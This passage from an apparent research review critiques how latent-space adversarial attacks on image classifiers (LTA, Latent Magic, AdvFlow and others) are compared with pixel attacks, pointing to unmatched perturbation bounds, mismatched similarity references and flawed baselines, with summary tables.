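Methods that greatly improve transfer between ordinary models had little effect on these defended models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the six competing attacks that update pixels averaged between 52.2% and 83.4% on the nine ordinary models, but were all between 40.9% and 44.8% under adversarial training. DiffAttack, which uses a generative model as LTA does, had the lowest average of all on ordinary models, 51.1%, but the highest result among the competitors under adversarial training, 46.5%.

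Shaar and colleagues' table doesn't give defended models' results on clean images or plain reconstructions. Some of the 41% to 45% may be mistakes the models make without an attack. If so, LTA's relative advantage would be larger than it appears from the raw rates, but part of that advantage could come from the VAE's reconstruction alone.

LTA's perturbations also exceed the stated budget on at least some images, and they grow during the search. When Shaar and colleagues increased the number of steps from 50 to 200, transfer improved steadily while image quality declined. Longer searches may have improved transfer partly by making larger changes. A fair comparison would clip LTA's perturbations to 16/255 before testing the images, or allow the pixel attacks the same RMSE as LTA.

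The low-frequency control is easy to build for LTA. A grid of 37 × 37 changes in each of three colour channels has 4,107 variables, close to the VAE's 4,096. The attacker would enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels, add it to the original and clip the result, using the same transformations and number of steps as LTA. If this attack transferred to adversarially trained models as well as LTA does, LTA's advantage there would not depend on what Stable Diffusion's VAE has learned.

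On defended models, the Gabor-frame attack also did better than AutoAttack, and AdvFlow did slightly better than NATTACK. SimBA's fixed DCT directions are only a partial control for AdvFlow, because SimBA searches differently. These results make it plausible that structured changes work well against defended models, but they don't show that the structure has to be learned.

### Comparisons without a pixel bound

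Zheng's *Latent Magic* shows how a comparison can go wrong when only the pixel attack has a bound. The attack takes 30 plain gradient steps on the codes of a Stable Diffusion VAE and returns the decoded image without limiting its distance from the original. One example has an ℓ∞ change of 0.82, or about 209/255, while the pixel attacks in the main comparison had a budget of 10/255.

The table gives the accuracy that remains after each attack, so lower figures are better for the attacker. The last three columns give averages over the three models not used to make the examples.

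| Model attacked directly | PGD, same model | Latent attack, same model | PGD, other models | One-step FGSM, other models | Latent attack, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 1.1% | 2.0% | 53.3% | 57.8% | 39.9% |
| FocalNet | 1.9% | 3.0% | 56.8% | 60.8% | 41.0% |
| ViT-B | 0.3% | 0.2% | 75.1% | 62.7% | 67.0% |

Even without a bound, the latent attack was slightly weaker than PGD on two of the three models attacked directly. It transferred better than PGD in every case, but without a shared budget we can't separate the effect of the latent space from that of larger changes. For examples crafted on ViT-B, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) transferred better than either attack, despite taking a single step. The paper also appears to exaggerate the latent attack's lead by mistake, since it prints PGD's average accuracy on ConvNeXt as 54.0%, but the four results in that row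 average 40.3%.

Zheng argues that ℓ∞ limits don't suit latent attacks, because the image with a change of 0.82 looks almost untouched, while PGD with the same limit ruins the picture. This is a reasonable objection to ℓ∞ as a measure of visibility, since moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change a few pixel values by almost their full range. It supports using a different measure for both attacks, but not leaving one of them unbounded.

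The measure Zheng proposes, SDM, compares the loss of accuracy with the loss of structural similarity (SSIM). Ignoring the sign, it is approximately

|ln(1 − 0.999·ΔAcc)| / ΔS,

where ΔAcc is the share of accuracy lost and ΔS the share of SSIM lost. On ConvNeXt, the latent attack scores 153.8 and PGD 22.5. However, Zheng measures PGD's loss of similarity from the original image and the latent attack's loss from the VAE's reconstruction, so the reconstruction error costs the latent attack nothing.

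The scores correspond to an SSIM loss of about 2.4% for the latent attack, measured against the reconstruction, and about 19% for PGD, measured against the original. Shaar and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.84 for plain reconstructions by a closely related VAE. If Zheng's VAE reconstructed images equally well, the latent attack's loss against the original would be about 18% and its score about 21, slightly below PGD's. This estimate is rough because the VAE versions and possibly the image sizes differ, but it suggests that the choice of reference could explain the latent attack's entire sevenfold lead. Zheng acknowledges that comparing SDM scores with those of pixel attacks is unfair.

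Other studies have similar problems. *Exploring Adversarial Fake Images on Face Manifold* (2021) changes a face generator's codes until two detectors of fake images fail completely. PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 left their accuracy at 60% and 63%, which the paper attributes to the small size of the perturbation. If the perturbation is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, this budget allows a change of only about 0.2/255 per value, so rounding to 8 bits would remove most of it. PGD under an ℓ∞ bound did about as well as changing the codes.

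*Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning* (2020) reports its results alongside those of 20-step PGD but warns that the two are not comparable. Raising PGD's budget makes the noise more visible, while raising the latent attack's noise level produces a different realistic image. A person might then label the new image differently, in which case the classifier may not be wrong.

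In *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, Shukla and Banerjee (2023) drop the norm bound and report targeted success rates of 92.86% on MNIST and 85.74% on CIFAR-10. But they train the classifier together with the generator, and the training rewards the classifier for giving the generated images the chosen wrong label. For one target digit, the classifier's accuracy on unaltered MNIST images was only 54.14%. The success rates show that two networks can be trained together to produce a chosen wrong label. They are not comparable with the success rates of attacks on a classifier that someone else has already trained.

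### The attacks side by side

The table covers the main code searches and the related attacks that constrain or sample perturbations through a transform. "Verified" means that the finished images were checked against the bound, not just that the method states one.

| Attack | Setting | Bound | Verified? | Baseline | Main doubt about the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier attack on Defense-GAN | white-box | ℓ2 of 4.0 | the paper states it, without listing distances | pixel attack with a straight-through gradient | weak baseline; some digits may have changed class |
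| Čermák and Adam | white-box | none; minimises the distance | distances reported, some impossibly large | C&W on pixels | unreliable distance scale |
| Gabor frame | transfer | ellipsoid matched to ℓ∞ by volume | no pixel changes reported | AutoAttack and F-PGD | pixel changes may be larger; no specialised transfer baseline |
| TREMBA | score queries | ℓ∞ of 0.03125 for most tests | guaranteed by tanh, before rounding | NES on pixels and others | query counts leave out training on source networks |
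| AdvFlow | score queries | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | guaranteed by projection, before rounding | NATTACK and others | query averages leave out harder images |
| LTA | transfer | ℓ∞ of 16/255, by penalty | no; average PSNR implies violations | seven transfer attacks | larger changes and unmatched gradient counts |
| AutoZOOM | score queries | none; distance penalty | distances reported, with an unclear formula | ZOO and a bilinear decoder | the trained decoder's benefit depends on λ and the distance limit |
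| QEBA | label-only queries | MSE limits | yes, for unrounded images | HopSkipJump on pixels | only 50 pairs of images per dataset |
| *Latent Magic* | white-box and transfer | none | one example at 0.82 in ℓ∞ | PGD and FGSM at 10/255 | only the baselines had a pixel bound |
| Face-manifold attack | white-box | none shared with the baselines | no | PGD and FGSM | the ℓ2 baseline had a tiny budget |
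| Latent space poisoning | not matched to PGD | noise level in the code | no | 20-step PGD | the image may become a different one |
| Shukla and Banerjee | classifier trained with the attack | none | no | movement through an autoencoder's codes | the classifier learned to give the wrong labels |
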